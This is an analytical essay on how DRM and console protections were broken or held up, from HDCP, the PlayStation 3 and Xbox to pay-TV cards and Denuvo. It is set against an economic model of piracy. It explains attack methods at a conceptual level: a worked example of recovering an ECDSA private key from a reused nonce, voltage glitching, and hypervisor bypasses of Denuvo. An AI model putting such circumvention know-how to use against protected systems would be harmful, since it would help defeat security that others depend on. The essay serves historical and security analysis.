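Publishing the flaw made little difference to the industry. About five years later, Hollywood still planned to rely on HDCP, according to *HDCP Could Have Been Better*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In 2010 somebody posted a master key online, and Intel confirmed that it was real, Dark Reading reported in *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. The key could have been computed with the 2001 method or leaked from inside the licensing authority, and the key alone isn't enough to tell which.

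Schneier's *Master HDCP Key Cracked* quotes a report that expected the HDCP crack to cause less piracy than DeCSS had. CSS could run in software, so anyone could download a program that removed it. HDCP needed custom hardware, so the more likely danger was a manufacturer selling black-market devices. The master key eliminated almost all the work of breaking HDCP, but each user would still have had to buy a device.

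### The same random number twice

Sony misused a sound algorithm in the PlayStation 3. The console ran only programs that Sony had signed with ECDSA, a standard digital signature algorithm. Sony made signatures with a private key, *d*, and the consoles held a matching public key that could check signatures but not make them.

To sign a program, the signer first reduces it to a number *z*, called its hash, and picks a fresh random number *k*. The signature is a pair of numbers, *r* and *s*. The first depends only on *k* and some public constants. The second is

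*s* = (*z* + *r**d*)/*k* modulo *n*.

"Modulo *n*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed public number *n*. Here, *a*/*b* means the number that, when multiplied by *b*, gives the same remainder as *a*.

Anyone who can read the signature knows *z*, *r*, *s* and *n*, but not *k* or *d*. That is one equation with two unknowns. A second signature normally adds an equation and a new unknown, because it has its own *k*. If the signer uses the same *k* again, though, there are two equations and still only two unknowns. Subtracting one from the other removes *d*:

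*s*₁ − *s*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*k*, so *k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂).

Putting *k* back into the first equation gives the private key:

*d* = (*s*₁*k* − *z*₁)/*r*.

As an example with small numbers, let *n* = 23 and *r* = 9, and take two signatures with (*z*₁, *s*₁) = (4, 18) and (*z*₂, *s*₂) = (10, 10). Then *z*₁ − *z*₂ = −6, which equals 17 modulo 23, and *s*₁ − *s*₂ = 8. So 8*k* must equal 17 modulo 23, which gives *k* = 5, because 8 × 5 = 40 = 23 + 17.

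Next, *s*₁*k* − *z*₁ = 18 × 5 − 4 = 86, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23. So 9*d* must also leave 17 when divided by 23, which makes *d* 7, because 9 × 7 = 63 = 2 × 23 + 17. Sony's *n* was dozens of digits long, but a computer can do the same calculation almost instantly.

A repeated *k* is also easy to detect, because it produces the same *r* in every signature. However, Sony had encrypted its program files, so hackers needed the decryption keys before they could study the signatures. bushing and colleagues got those keys through an error in the code that handled revocation, the feature Sony had added to block compromised software. One of the console's loading programs copied a list of banned software into protected memory without checking the list's length, so an oversized list could overwrite the program.

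With *d*, anyone could sign a program exactly as Sony did. For comparison, bushing and colleagues' slides include their own signing code, which draws 30 fresh random bytes for each signature. A reader of *Sony PS3 Security Broken* (Schneier, 2011) asked whether needing a good random number for every signature was itself an undesirable property of ECDSA. The criticism is fair, since repeating the number even once exposes the key permanently, but engineers knew about the danger and Sony could easily have avoided it.

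The console's other defences were also weaker than their names suggested. The hypervisor didn't check that only approved programs ran. Sony had added a separate security processor to keep the console's code secret, but once hackers controlled the main processor, they could use the security processor to decrypt the files.

### Seventeen mistakes in one console

*17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005) examines the first Xbox in the same way, classing eight of the mistakes as design, six as implementation and three as policy. Steil belonged to the group that put Linux on the console, so he was not a neutral judge, and his advice that companies should negotiate with hackers suited his own project. But working attacks support most of his technical points.

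The Xbox checked its software in a chain. A hidden start-up program of 512 bytes checked a second loader, the loader checked the operating system, and the operating system checked the signature on each game. To save money, Microsoft put the hidden program in a support chip instead of the main processor, so the program's secret key had to travel between the two chips every time the console started. Andrew Huang, a PhD student at MIT, built a device that could read this connection, which the developers had thought was too fast for anyone to read.

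The check on the loader failed to protect it. Microsoft planned to decrypt the loader and confirm that its last four bytes were correct. That works with a cipher in which one altered byte garbles everything after it. An early version of the program used the RC5 cipher, which Steil said behaved this way, but Microsoft later replaced it with RC4, which decrypts each byte independently. Anyone with the key could then change everything but the last four bytes of the loader without failing the check.

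Microsoft opened another hole when it switched from AMD to Intel processors during development. If the check failed, the start-up program was supposed to run past the end of the processor's memory and halt. AMD's processors halt there, but Intel's continue from the beginning of memory, where an attacker could have put instructions. Microsoft apparently never tested the code again after the switch.

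Microsoft responded by scrapping thousands of chips and ordering new ones. The new version checked the loader with TEA, another small cipher, although a standard textbook warned against using it for this purpose. Changing two particular bits of a number did not change the result of the check. The new version also left the Intel hole open. Steil's group extracted the new secret program within days of getting the revised consoles, and Microsoft decided against paying for a third version.

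The game signatures used RSA, another standard algorithm, and Steil's group found no bug in that code. They bypassed it using saved games, which players could copy from a USB stick. Many games failed to check the length of items such as the player's name, and an overlong name could let an attacker take control of the game. Microsoft let every game run with full control of the machine, so the attacker could then take over the console. The group also found that the console's main menu verified all its data files except the two font files, and that the code for reading fonts had a bug as well. Steil listed five weaknesses that this attack needed, and fixing any one would have stopped it.

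When Microsoft blocked the faulty menu program, hackers replaced it with a different Microsoft program that had the same bug. Microsoft blocked that too, and the hackers found a third on the discs of games that used Microsoft's online service. Those games ran the program every time they started, and Microsoft, like the AACS studios, couldn't change discs it had already sold. Blocking the program would therefore have stopped customers from playing games they had bought.

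Anderson thought that disguising the code of DVD players may have raised the effort of reverse engineering from a few days to a few weeks, a short but real delay. Steil therefore goes too far in concluding that obstacles do not slow hackers significantly and that companies should either make an attack impossible or not bother.

### Leaks by insiders and partners

Some secrets got out without any technical attack. The complete source code of the Xbox leaked, and people who wanted to run copied games used it to build modified operating systems. They had already been building these by altering the finished program, so the leak only made their work easier. Steil thought it mattered more that very few people at Microsoft seemed to have reviewed the security code, which he knew interns had worked on.

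A leak did Sony more harm. After the company fixed the hole that the PSJailbreak device used, hackers obtained a Sony service program. They used it, with keys extracted from the console's service mode, to return updated consoles to the older, vulnerable software, and bushing and colleagues listed the result as "More Piracy".

One pay-TV operator lost its master keys through carelessness. Somebody bought a second-hand PC, looked through its deleted files out of curiosity, and recovered the operator's entire subscriber management system, including the keys. Hobbyists used the keys to write software that imitated a subscriber's smartcard but, unlike a real card, ignored commands to deactivate.

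Whether a leak breaks a protection depends on what it reveals. CSS depended on its algorithm staying secret, and it was broken within weeks of the algorithm becoming public. The standard European scrambling algorithm for digital television, also secret, leaked in 2002, but the 2020 edition of *Copyright and DRM* dates the first attack on it to 2011. Even that attack was barely practical because it needed eight terabytes of precomputed data, and pirates copied the smartcards instead.

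Licensees may also have little reason to protect someone else's property. Film studios wanted DVD players to refuse discs from other parts of the world, but customers preferred players that accepted them. Anderson writes that every manufacturer therefore wanted to sell the second most insecure player on the market, which would attract buyers without angering the studios.

### How often did the cipher fail?

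| System | How attackers got in | Did the cryptography itself fail? |
|---|---|---|
| CSS | a player key from Xing's software | yes, but after the first break |
| AACS | keys in the memory of PCs | no |
| HDCP | a linear relation between devices' keys | yes, in the key scheme |
| PlayStation 3 | a private key calculated from a repeated *k* | no, Sony misused it |
| First Xbox | a key read between two chips, then faulty checks | no, Microsoft misused it |
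| Pay-TV smartcards, 1990s | secrets extracted from the cards | yes, but pirates seldom needed that |
| One operator's pay-TV system | master keys on a second-hand PC | no |
| Digital television | cloned smartcards | barely, in 2011 |

In all eight cases, something other than a weak cipher first let people copy the work. CSS had a very weak cipher, but its attackers already had a key when they broke it. The scrambling in 1990s pay-TV was also weak. In 1995 the researcher Markus Kuhn used the similarity between neighbouring lines to restore the scrambled pictures without a key, but he needed a university supercomputer to do it live. Commercial pirates instead sold forged cards, because customers could just plug them in.

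In six of the eight cases, attackers found a secret that was already within their reach, whether in a program, in a card, on a connection between chips or on a discarded disk. For the PlayStation 3, hackers calculated Sony's private key, which was possible only because Sony had misused the algorithm. HDCP is the only case where the mathematical design was the main failure, and the flaw was in how the authority made the keys, not in the cipher that scrambled the pictures.

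These are well-documented cases, not a random sample, so the proportions are only a rough guide. But the pattern also holds for QTFairUse and the attacks on the original Switch and the Xbox One, none of which required breaking a cipher.

The industry replaced CSS, whose cipher a home PC could break in seconds, with AACS, which had a much stronger cipher. AACS was still broken much sooner after its release than CSS had been. The comparison isn't a fair one, because by 2006 many more people knew how to attack such systems. But better encryption could do little for AACS when attackers could get its keys from the memory of customers' computers without breaking the cipher.

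## Why did a few protections last for years?

AACS could not keep its keys out of the memory of customers' PCs, because the film studios did not design those PCs. Console makers design their own machines, so they can decide which parts ever hold a key. Microsoft used this control thoroughly in the Xbox One, which took hackers twelve years to break, or ten if the 2024 kernel exploit counts. The design may not be the only reason it lasted. Hackers also had less to gain from breaking the Xbox One than from breaking most consoles, and Microsoft could replace nearly all of its defences over the internet after selling it.

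### One chip to trust

Tony Chen, who explained the design in public, reported in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019) that nobody had cracked the Xbox One to allow piracy or cheating in its first six years or so. Chen helped build Microsoft's online gaming service before he moved to console security in 2011, according to his Microsoft staff profile, *Tony Chen*. He gave the talk more than once that autumn, and 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) summarises the Redmond version.

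Chen started from the premise that the owner is the attacker. Security engineers normally protect a PC's owner from outsiders, but a console's owner may want to cheat in online games or play copied ones. Microsoft's engineers therefore assumed that the owner could attach equipment to every exposed pin and swap any component for one that imitated it. They treated any data from the flash memory, hard drive, disc drive and even working memory as possibly false.

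The designers of the protections that lasted trusted only the inside of the main chip. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on circuit boards by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, explains why engineers often make this choice. The parts an attacker must reach on a board are between a hundred and a million times larger than those inside a chip. An attacker can reach the parts on a board with a soldering iron and a microscope, but needs expensive laboratory equipment to reach those inside a chip. The first Xbox sent a secret key across the board between two chips, and Huang read it there.

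The Xbox One's main chip contains a small separate computer, the security processor, that handles all the console's secrets. No other part of the chip can read them. This corrected a weakness of the Xbox 360, where anyone who took over the main processor could read important keys.

When the console starts, the security processor runs the boot ROM, a program fixed permanently in the silicon at the factory. The boot ROM contains only about 19 kilobytes of code, which made it practical for Microsoft to review closely. It decrypts and checks the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Each key is available only at the stage that needs it. The most important one, which 3mdeb calls the global key, becomes unreachable once the boot ROM finishes, so a hacker who takes over a later program cannot get it.

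The chip also decrypts each game and re-encrypts it under a different key before sending it to working memory. Somebody who taps the wires to that memory gets only scrambled data, whereas AACS keys were readable in a PC's memory while a film played. Harrison and colleagues add that games, system functions and hardware drivers run in separate compartments, each with its own memory keys, so a bug in a game doesn't expose the rest.

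Chen also said that an attack had to cost more than ten games, or about $600. This makes most sense as a target for the repeat cost *c*. If a pirate hopes to save the price of ten games, *v* is $600. Any *c* above that makes *v* − *c* negative, so the earlier inequality, *n*(*v* − *c*) > *F*, fails however many people own the console and however little the first break cost.

The budget also shows which attacks Microsoft decided not to prevent. By 3mdeb's account, Chen described a group who bought several consoles and removed the chip's layers one by one to map its circuits and find places to drill. Such work costs far more than $600, so few owners would repeat it on their own machines. But a per-console budget is the wrong measure for a secret that many consoles share, such as the global key, because an attacker has to extract it only once.

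### How Bliss worked

Markus Gaasedelen's attack, Bliss, briefly disturbed the chip's voltage so that the processor carried out an instruction wrongly. It did not depend on a programming mistake like those in the first Xbox. Hackers had used a similar attack on the Xbox 360, where a well-timed pulse made the console accept altered software. Microsoft ended those attacks in the last version of the 360 by adding random delays and repeating important checks.

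The Xbox One had random delays in its boot ROM from the beginning, and Microsoft had turned off the signals engineers use to follow a program's progress. Gaasedelen therefore had to infer what the chip was doing from indirect evidence such as its power consumption. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* describes how he then used two faults in the same start-up. The first made the processor skip the step that switches on memory protection. The second disturbed the processor while it was copying data from flash memory, making it run instructions he had put there. This happened before the console had checked any signatures, so he controlled everything that came afterwards.

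Each fault worked about 1% of the time. If the second is no more or less likely once the first has worked, the chance of getting both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*N*, which is 63% for 10,000 attempts and 95% for 30,000. At one attempt per second, an illustrative rate, 10,000 attempts would take just under three hours and 30,000 more than eight.

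Those odds apply only to someone who already knows the right settings. Finding them took Gaasedelen millions of restarts, which is why the first break took so much work even though the idea behind the attack was decades old. Harrison and colleagues, who wrote before Bliss, thought random delays and missing timing signals made it nearly impossible to build a stable attack of this kind. The attack is unstable, failing 9,999 times in 10,000, but a machine can restart a console all night and the attacker needs it to work only once.

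### What the next owner has to do

Gaasedelen has already broken the Xbox One's protection, but anyone who wants to repeat the attack still has to modify the hardware of their own console. The work includes soldering on a microcontroller and removing capacitors, and the attack is limited to the 2013 model, according to Particle.news' *Voltage-Glitch Hack Cracks the Original 2013 Xbox One's Boot ROM*.

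Nobody can change the boot ROM after the chip leaves the factory, so Microsoft can't patch it and the hacker can't remove its checks. Each time the console starts, it runs the original program, and both faults have to succeed again. The Switch 2 jailbreak also vanishes at shutdown. This is less of a problem because the jailbreak requires no soldering, but Handheld Spot's *The Switch 2 Is Jailbroken, But a Tethered Hack Kills Portability* (2026) still dismisses the jailbreak as a research demonstration.

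Whether Bliss meets Chen's $600 target depends on how one values labour. A microcontroller costs a few dollars, so the parts almost certainly cost less than ten games. The skill and waiting time make Bliss expensive to repeat, but a company could reduce both by selling a modchip with the right settings already programmed, as sellers did for the Xbox 360. By 2026, however, few people had much to gain from free copies of games for a console that Microsoft had stopped making years earlier.

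Once games have been extracted from a console, people can play them without attacking a console themselves. In a Hacker News discussion of Bliss started by crtasm, one participant said that hobbyists used the 2024 exploit to extract games, then helped to develop a program that runs Xbox One software on a PC. They wanted to play *Minecraft: Xbox One Edition*, which differed in many small details from the PC version, and they got it working. Players of that copy did not need an Xbox. Chen's budget covers only the cost of attacking a console, so it could not prevent this.

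### Did anyone want to break it?

Many participants in crtasm's thread thought the console had survived because hackers had little reason to attack it. Most of its games were also on PC, often in better versions, so pirates could copy them there. Hobbyists could legally run homemade software, including emulators of older consoles, by registering with Microsoft and using developer mode. Others thought hackers were making excuses for having failed, and one replied that the security was ahead of its time and would have taken a long time to break even with stronger incentives.

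The dates support that last view. The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013, but Microsoft did not offer developer mode until March 2016, 28 months later. Microsoft also did not make it general policy to release its own major games on PC until 2016. Until developer mode arrived, hobbyists who wanted to run their own software had the same reason to attack the Xbox One as any other locked console, and the median device on Steil's list was hacked in 3.5 months.

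Low interest may still be part of the explanation. Many games from other publishers were on PC from the start, and the PlayStation 4 sold about twice as many units as the Xbox One, so the PlayStation was a more attractive target. But these reasons would have to explain why hackers ignored a console that tens of millions of people owned. Pure Xbox quotes Gaasedelen calling the hack a task that "many wrote off as impossible", which suggests that some people stayed away because it looked too hard, and not only because they weren't interested. More plausibly, the design kept hackers out for the first few years, and developer mode then drew away some of those who might have persisted.

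Another participant in the thread proposed the Switch 2 as a test, because it had a heavily revised security chip and, unlike the Xbox One, plenty of games that were not on PC. If hackers had still not cracked it by 2035, the participant argued, strong design would be the explanation. The first public jailbreak came about seven months after this proposal. A second participant had predicted that any hole would be short-lived, because Nintendo could close it and require the newest software for new games. Nintendo did close the hole, and the jailbreak had never run copied games.

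Motive is also a popular explanation for the Xbox Series X and S, which followed the Xbox One in 2020. Barr (2026), in *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End*, argues that hackers have largely left them alone because Microsoft treats its players better than Sony does. His main example is Microsoft's plan to give people digital licences for games they own on disc, but that plan is too new to explain why the consoles had already lasted for years. Their security descends from the Xbox One's, and that explanation is at least consistent with the dates.

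### Linux on the PlayStation 3

The PlayStation 3 is a better test of motive. Its protection lasted about four years even though Sony reused the same random number in its cryptographic signatures, so something other than strong protection must have helped.

In *Playstation 3 Hacking*, Steil attributed the console's long resistance to its support for Linux. He argued that skilled hackers mostly want to run Linux or homemade programs, and that piracy is a side effect of their work. The console's official option for installing Linux, called OtherOS, ran it on top of the hypervisor and didn't let it use all of the hardware, but Steil thought this was enough to satisfy the people who would otherwise have broken the console. Hotz's partial attack came four months after Sony left OtherOS out of the new slim model. In April 2010 Sony removed the option from older consoles too, through an update that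 owners needed for online play. PSJailbreak and fail0verflow's final break both followed that year, about a year after the slim model.

Steil even claimed that if Sony had kept OtherOS, the PlayStation 3 would have been the first such system never to be hacked. His readers disagreed, often angrily, pointing out that companies sold modchips for around $150, mostly to people who wanted copied games, and that the first hack of the Xbox 360's disc drive did not help people run Linux. One claimed that an early Xbox hack had circulated privately for loading pirated games before its makers released it as a Linux loader. The same reader admitted that he had written a piracy hack himself and added restrictions on copying only to protect himself. Steil's own table also lists piracy as the reason for hacking the PlayStation 2.

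These objections show that hackers' public statements are poor evidence of motive, but they don't explain why pirates, who wanted free PlayStation 3 games from the day the console went on sale, had to wait almost four years for them. GamesIndustry.biz's *Deep Insecurity* explains the delay by distinguishing people who find flaws from people who turn flaws into products. Many of those who make the products were already trying to break the console before Sony removed Linux, but they lacked the skill. Most of those who find flaws had no interest in breaking it until Linux was removed.

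A commenter on Steil's article offered an economic reason for the same division. Finding a flaw depends partly on luck, so nobody can buy a hack for a known price, and businesses are reluctant to pay for the search. Once somebody has shown that a console can be broken, selling the method is a much safer investment. In the inequality, hobbyists often bear *F* for their own reasons, and pirates then collect *n*(*v* − *c*). A company that satisfies the hobbyists can therefore delay the pirates. PSJailbreak is an exception, since a company apparently paid for both the search and the product.

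OtherOS can also be seen as a weakness. Hotz used it to mount his attack, and Sony removed it from older consoles after he had shown that it might be a way in. The option gave hackers less reason to attack, but it also gave them a place to start. It may even have helped Sony by accident, because people who started from Linux ran into the hypervisor, while PSJailbreak avoided it and attacked the system that ran the games.

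OtherOS probably delayed the breaking of Sony's console, given how badly the console's signatures failed once capable people examined them. Steil's stronger claim, that the protection could have lasted forever, is hard to believe because one curious person could have found the repeated number at any time. OtherOS also cost Sony money, because Sony sold the console at a loss in the early years and expected to recover the loss from games, which Linux users might never buy. The US Department of Defense, for example, built a supercomputer out of 1,760 of the consoles.

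### Changing the lock after the sale

The Xbox One's designers expected hackers to break some of its software eventually. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the published summary of Gaasedelen's talk, describes every layer above the boot ROM as disposable. Microsoft could replace any of these layers and change the keys along with it, so someone who broke one version could keep using it but could not decrypt or run later updates and games.

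This works only if owners can't go back to the old software. The console records the oldest version it may run by blowing tiny fuses in the chip, which software can't undo. The PlayStation 3 lost this kind of protection when Sony's service program leaked. The Xbox 360 had fuses, but hackers bypassed them by exploiting a careless check. The console compared a secret value one byte at a time and stopped at the first mistake, so hackers could tell from the time it took how many bytes were right. Guessing each byte of a 16-byte value separately takes at most 256 × 16 = 4,096 tries, whereas guessing them all at once could take 256¹⁶. Harrison and colleagues report that the attack took less than a day, after which the console accepted an old version with a known security hole.

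Pay-TV operators had relied on renewal since the 1990s. A subscriber's smartcard held the secrets that unscrambled the channels, and the receiver was otherwise much the same for everyone. When pirates copied a card, the operator could mail subscribers new ones and then stop sending signals that the old ones could decode. Every forged card stopped working on the same day, and the forgers had to spend *F* again to break the new design.

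Renewal also makes each forgery less valuable. Take the earlier figures for Sky, with a subscription of $20 a month, a forged card that costs $40 to make and deliver, and $105,000 for reverse engineering. If the forged card works for *T* months, then *v* is 20*T*, and the break pays when

*n*(20*T* − 40) > 105,000.

| Months the forged card works | Gain per buyer | Buyers needed to cover *F* |
|---|---|---|
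| 12 | $200 | 525 |
| 6 | $80 | about 1,310 |
| 3 | $20 | 5,250 |
| 2 | $0 | no number is enough |

A breakable card is good enough for the operator if it takes so long to break, relative to its price, that pirates can't afford to do it. But replacing cards is expensive. If they cost $5 each, for example, an operator with ten million subscribers would spend $50 million to replace them all, so it could hardly do so every two months.

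Broadcasting countermeasures was much cheaper. The American satellite operator DirecTV could send small updates to the cards in its subscribers' receivers, and pirates who had altered genuine cards had to accept many of them to keep watching. Over several months in 2000, DirecTV sent fragments of code that did nothing obvious individually but together formed a program. On 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV used the program to find altered cards and write to a part of their memory that nobody could erase. Hackers who examined the cards reported that the first bytes of this memory now spelled "GAME OVER". The cards got stuck whenever they started, and pirates called the day Black Sunday.

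DirecTV's advantage was that it could prepare in secret and attack every altered card at once, on a date when their owners most wanted to watch television. Some pirates recovered cards with devices that disturbed the card's power or timing so that it skipped the damaged part, an earlier form of the technique Gaasedelen used on the Xbox One. Others imitated the card on a PC. Both methods raised *c*, and DirecTV later retired that generation of cards.

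Renewal is less effective when pirates use a genuine card. In card sharing, one subscriber's card produces the short-lived keys that unscramble a channel, and a computer sends them over the internet to many receivers within seconds. A new card design doesn't help because the pirate receives the new card along with every other subscriber, so the operator has to find the pirate's account and close it.

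Renewal also depends on the owner repairing holes faster than attackers find them. The PlayStation 5 update that a hacker apparently beat within days in October 2026 suggests that this has become harder. In *jailbreaking the switch 2*, Hajhamid (2026) recalls that Codex failed when he first asked it to get his code running without him. Working together, they then took two weeks, slightly less than the 19 days Nintendo took to close the hole. When breaking a version takes about as long as repairing it, the owner can keep up only by continuing to pay engineers, and any customer who declines an update keeps an unlocked console.

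### What the customer never receives

All the protections described so far gave the customer a complete product and tried to limit what the customer could do with it. The alternative is to leave out part of the product. In an online game, the player's machine draws the pictures, while a server determines where the monsters are, who wins a fight and what each player owns. A pirate who copies every file on the disc still lacks the software that runs on the server.

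Keeping part of a product on the seller's server protects it for longer than a lock does, because even a skilled attacker can't copy that part from the customer's files. Attackers also have less access to a server than to a device they own. Gaasedelen restarted his console millions of times on his own bench, where Microsoft could neither see nor stop him. An attacker can't disturb the voltage of a server in a locked building and can only send it messages. The operator can count or refuse those messages, close the account that sends them, and repair the server the same afternoon without asking customers to install anything.

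The advantage depends on whether the server does work that the program needs. When Electronic Arts released the city-building game *SimCity* in March 2013, it required a permanent internet connection, and its developers said that the servers did a significant share of the calculations. Within two weeks a player had altered the game to run offline, and the cities ran much as before. The game used the servers for saving and for trading with neighbouring cities, but a single player's machine already had nearly everything else. The connection served mostly as copy protection, so a player could remove it as with other copy protection. The requirement had also kept paying customers out during the first days, when the servers couldn't cope with demand.

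When a game depends on its server, attackers have to rebuild the server software because they can't copy it. Fans of *World of Warcraft*, which Blizzard released in 2004, wrote their own server programs by studying the game's files and the messages it exchanged with the official servers. One of these unofficial servers, Nostalrius, had about 150,000 active players when it closed in 2016 under threat of legal action. It had two drawbacks that a cracked game on a file-sharing network doesn't have. Its volunteers had spent years reproducing how thousands of characters and quests behaved, but the result was still an imitation with its own errors. The server also needed someone to keep it running, which gave Blizzard a target for legal action.

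Console makers use servers to support their other defences. Sony can't force anyone to update a PlayStation 5, but it can keep consoles with old software off its network, so an owner who wants to keep a console unlocked has to give up online play. The strength of this protection depends on how much the owner values Sony's network, which matters a lot to someone who mainly plays against other people but not at all to someone who plays alone.

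Attackers can still break into a company's own computers and steal what it never gave to customers. In 2003 a German hacker got into the internal network of the game developer Valve and copied the source code of *Half-Life 2*, which soon spread across the internet. The game would not go on sale for another year, so there was no customer's machine to attack and no copy protection to break.

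## What was a delay worth, and did lawsuits lengthen it?

Copy protection that everyone expects to fail can still be worth paying for if it lasts through the weeks when most copies sell. Those weeks are the protected window, the period when preventing copying is worth money to a work's owner. The window is short for big PC games, and since 2014 many of their publishers have paid an Austrian company, Denuvo, to protect the games during it. Thomas Goebl of Denuvo told Game Informer (2016) that the important thing was to secure the first weeks after release, and that some piracy group would always find a crack.

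### How Denuvo works

Online game shops such as Steam run their own checks that a customer has bought a game. Crackers can usually remove those checks quickly, and Denuvo tries to stop them by making the program very hard to study or alter. The company therefore calls its product "anti-tamper" software rather than DRM, as Kotaku Australia explained when the product was new.

The first time someone starts a game protected by Denuvo, the software sends details of the PC's hardware to a server, which returns a licence that works only on that PC. Denuvo has also translated parts of the game's code into instructions for a virtual processor, and the game includes an interpreter to run them. These parts contain further checks on the licence and the hardware. A cracker has to work out what the undocumented instructions do and deal with every check hidden among them.

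Denuvo slows crackers down without solving the trusted-client problem, and it also inconveniences honest customers. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* lists limits on activations, repeated online checks and stuttering on weaker machines, although Denuvo denies that it affects performance. If the company turns off its servers, people may be unable to start games they bought. RSM's *Studie* mentions research from the Rotterdam School of Management suggesting that players rate games with Denuvo lower than games without it, and these problems seem to be the reason.

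### Twelve years of Denuvo

Crackers needed about a month to defeat the first version of Denuvo in 2014, according to Tom's Hardware. An improved version then held them off for about a year and a half. In early 2016 the Chinese cracking group 3DM, one of the best known, suggested that within two years there would be no free games to play. By October 2017 crackers were again releasing games on the day they went on sale, and *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* (Schneier, 2017) noted how quickly the protection was failing.

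Around 2018, Denuvo added another layer of obfuscation using a tool called VMProtect, and games took longer to crack. PC Gamer's *Denuvo DRM cracks seem to be happening faster and faster* (2019) gives 36 days for *Assassin's Creed: Odyssey*, 63 for *FIFA 19* and 64 for *Shadow of the Tomb Raider*. A year later crackers had caught up, taking four days for *Metro Exodus*, six for *Resident Evil 2* and thirteen for *Ace Combat 7*.

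From 2020 to 2025 most Denuvo games stayed uncracked, and the few cracks that appeared usually came well after release. Denuvo had improved, but there were also very few people trying to crack it. Tom's Hardware identifies only two in those years, first Empress and later voices38. A game could stay safe because they were busy with another, much as the GameCube did while hackers concentrated on the Xbox.

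In December 2025 a group called MKDev published a bypass that needed far less work per game. The player installs a hypervisor that runs beneath Windows, intercepts Denuvo's checks and supplies the expected answers. Denuvo runs as an ordinary program, so it has little ability to inspect anything beneath the operating system. MKDev demonstrated the method on *Persona 5 Royal* and explained how it worked, and other groups soon applied it to new games. A copy of *Resident Evil Requiem* appeared within an hour of release. By spring 2026, according to PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow as crackers claim all non-VR games*, crackers said they had bypassed every Denuvo game that did not require a virtual-reality headset.

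Using the bypass was more trouble than using a crack, because players had to turn off most of Windows' low-level security and give a stranger's software control of the whole machine. In the earlier inequality, the bypass lowered the first-break cost *F* but raised the repeat cost *c*. The first version also required players to turn off Secure Boot, which checks a PC's start-up software, and the people who repackage pirated games for easy downloading refused to carry it. A later version removed that requirement, which lowered *c*, and the repackagers then agreed to carry it.

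Irdeto, which owns Denuvo, promised a stronger version, and by autumn it had added defences against hypervisors. A new group, ARTIFACT, bypassed these too, although PlayGround.ru's *ARTIFACT выпустили крякфиксы для гипервизор-взломов с последней Denuvo* reports that the group had to issue fixes for crashes. When ARTIFACT bypassed Denuvo in *Phantom Blade Zero*, PlayGround.ru's *ARTIFACT выпустили гипервизор-взлом защиты Denuvo для Phantom Blade Zero* announced that release-day copies were back, which suggests that the new defences had interrupted them for some weeks. PlayGround.ru's *ARTIFACT выпустили гипервизор-взлом Denuvo для Dragon Quest Monsters* reports that by early December the group had also bypassed Denuvo in a *Dragon Quest Monsters* game on its release day.

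Conventional cracking also revived. In September 2026 a group called RUNE removed Denuvo and VMProtect from *Assassin's Creed Mirage* and presented the result as a proof of concept (Kicevski, 2026, *Assassin's Creed Mirage Crack Removes Denuvo and VMProtect*). The game was nearly three years old, so the crack probably cost its publisher very little.

### What each week was worth

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, tried to measure how much a crack costs and how quickly that cost falls. His study in *Entertainment Computing* covers 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Steam does not publish sales, so he estimated them from the numbers of user reviews and players, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. He compared games cracked early with games still uncracked at the same age.

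App2Top gives his estimates for three dates. The last column below applies them to a game that would have earned $50 million on PC if nobody had cracked it.

| First crack | Share of revenue lost | Loss on a $50 million game |
|---|---|---|
| In release week | 20% | $10 million |
| After six weeks | 5% | $2.5 million |
| After twelve weeks | almost none | about nothing |

The first six weeks of protection are therefore worth $7.5 million to this publisher, or an average of $1.25 million a week. The next six weeks are worth $2.5 million, or about $420,000 a week. After that, Denuvo protects so little revenue that Volckmann saw hardly any reason to keep it, especially since some players avoid games that use it. TechSpot notes that publishers including Ubisoft and Electronic Arts already remove it some months after release.

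Even short delays can pay for themselves. According to a contract that leaked from the developer Crytek in 2020, Denuvo's fee for one game was a little over €100,000 for the first year. At $1.25 million a week, protection would recover that fee in about a day for the imaginary $50 million game. For a game this size, it is therefore too strong to say, as a reader of Schneier's 2017 post did, that one day of protection is commercially useless, though the reader was also counting support costs and angry customers. A game expected to earn $1 million has at most $200,000 to lose, so protecting it would make sense only if the publisher expected Denuvo to hold for weeks.

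Press reports also attribute a mean of 15% and a median of 20% to the study, but they differ on what these figures measure. Heise's *Games* describes them as the share of revenue that cracked games lost in their first twelve weeks. TechSpot describes the 15% as the share of revenue that Denuvo protected, averaged over all the games.

TechSpot's reading fits the other results better. If a release-week crack costs a game 20% of its revenue, then 20% is the most that Denuvo can save, and it saves all of that when a game goes uncracked for twelve weeks. If more than half the games lasted that long, the median saving would be the full 20%, and the games cracked early would pull the mean down to something like 15%. Heise's reading would mean that the typical cracked game lost as much as one cracked in release week, even though Volckmann found that later cracks did much less damage. TweakTown's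 quotation from Volckmann makes clear that the 20% for a release-week crack is a separate estimate, which compares games cracked very early with what they would have earned uncracked.

### How random were the cracks?

The estimates assume that how soon a game was cracked was unrelated to how well it would have sold anyway. If so, the uncracked games show what the cracked ones would have earned without the crack. Volckmann tested this assumption by checking whether a game's features predicted an early crack. Neither price nor user ratings did, and Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* quotes him as finding that a game's characteristics "cannot explain its likelihood of being cracked".

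Accidental releases of unprotected copies support him. Crackers opened *Rage 2* and *Devil May Cry 5* on release day without defeating Denuvo, because copies without it had got out. The version of *Rage 2* in the publisher's own online shop lacked the protection that the Steam version had. Such a mistake has little to do with how many people want the game, so it comes close to the random event that the study needs.

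But crackers also choose their targets, and Volckmann's finding applied only to games that interested them. Their choices could bias the estimated loss in either direction. If they prefer games with long-lasting sales, cracked games would have earned more than uncracked ones without piracy, and the study would underestimate the loss. If they prefer heavily advertised games whose sales collapse after the first two weeks, some of that collapse would look like the effect of a crack.

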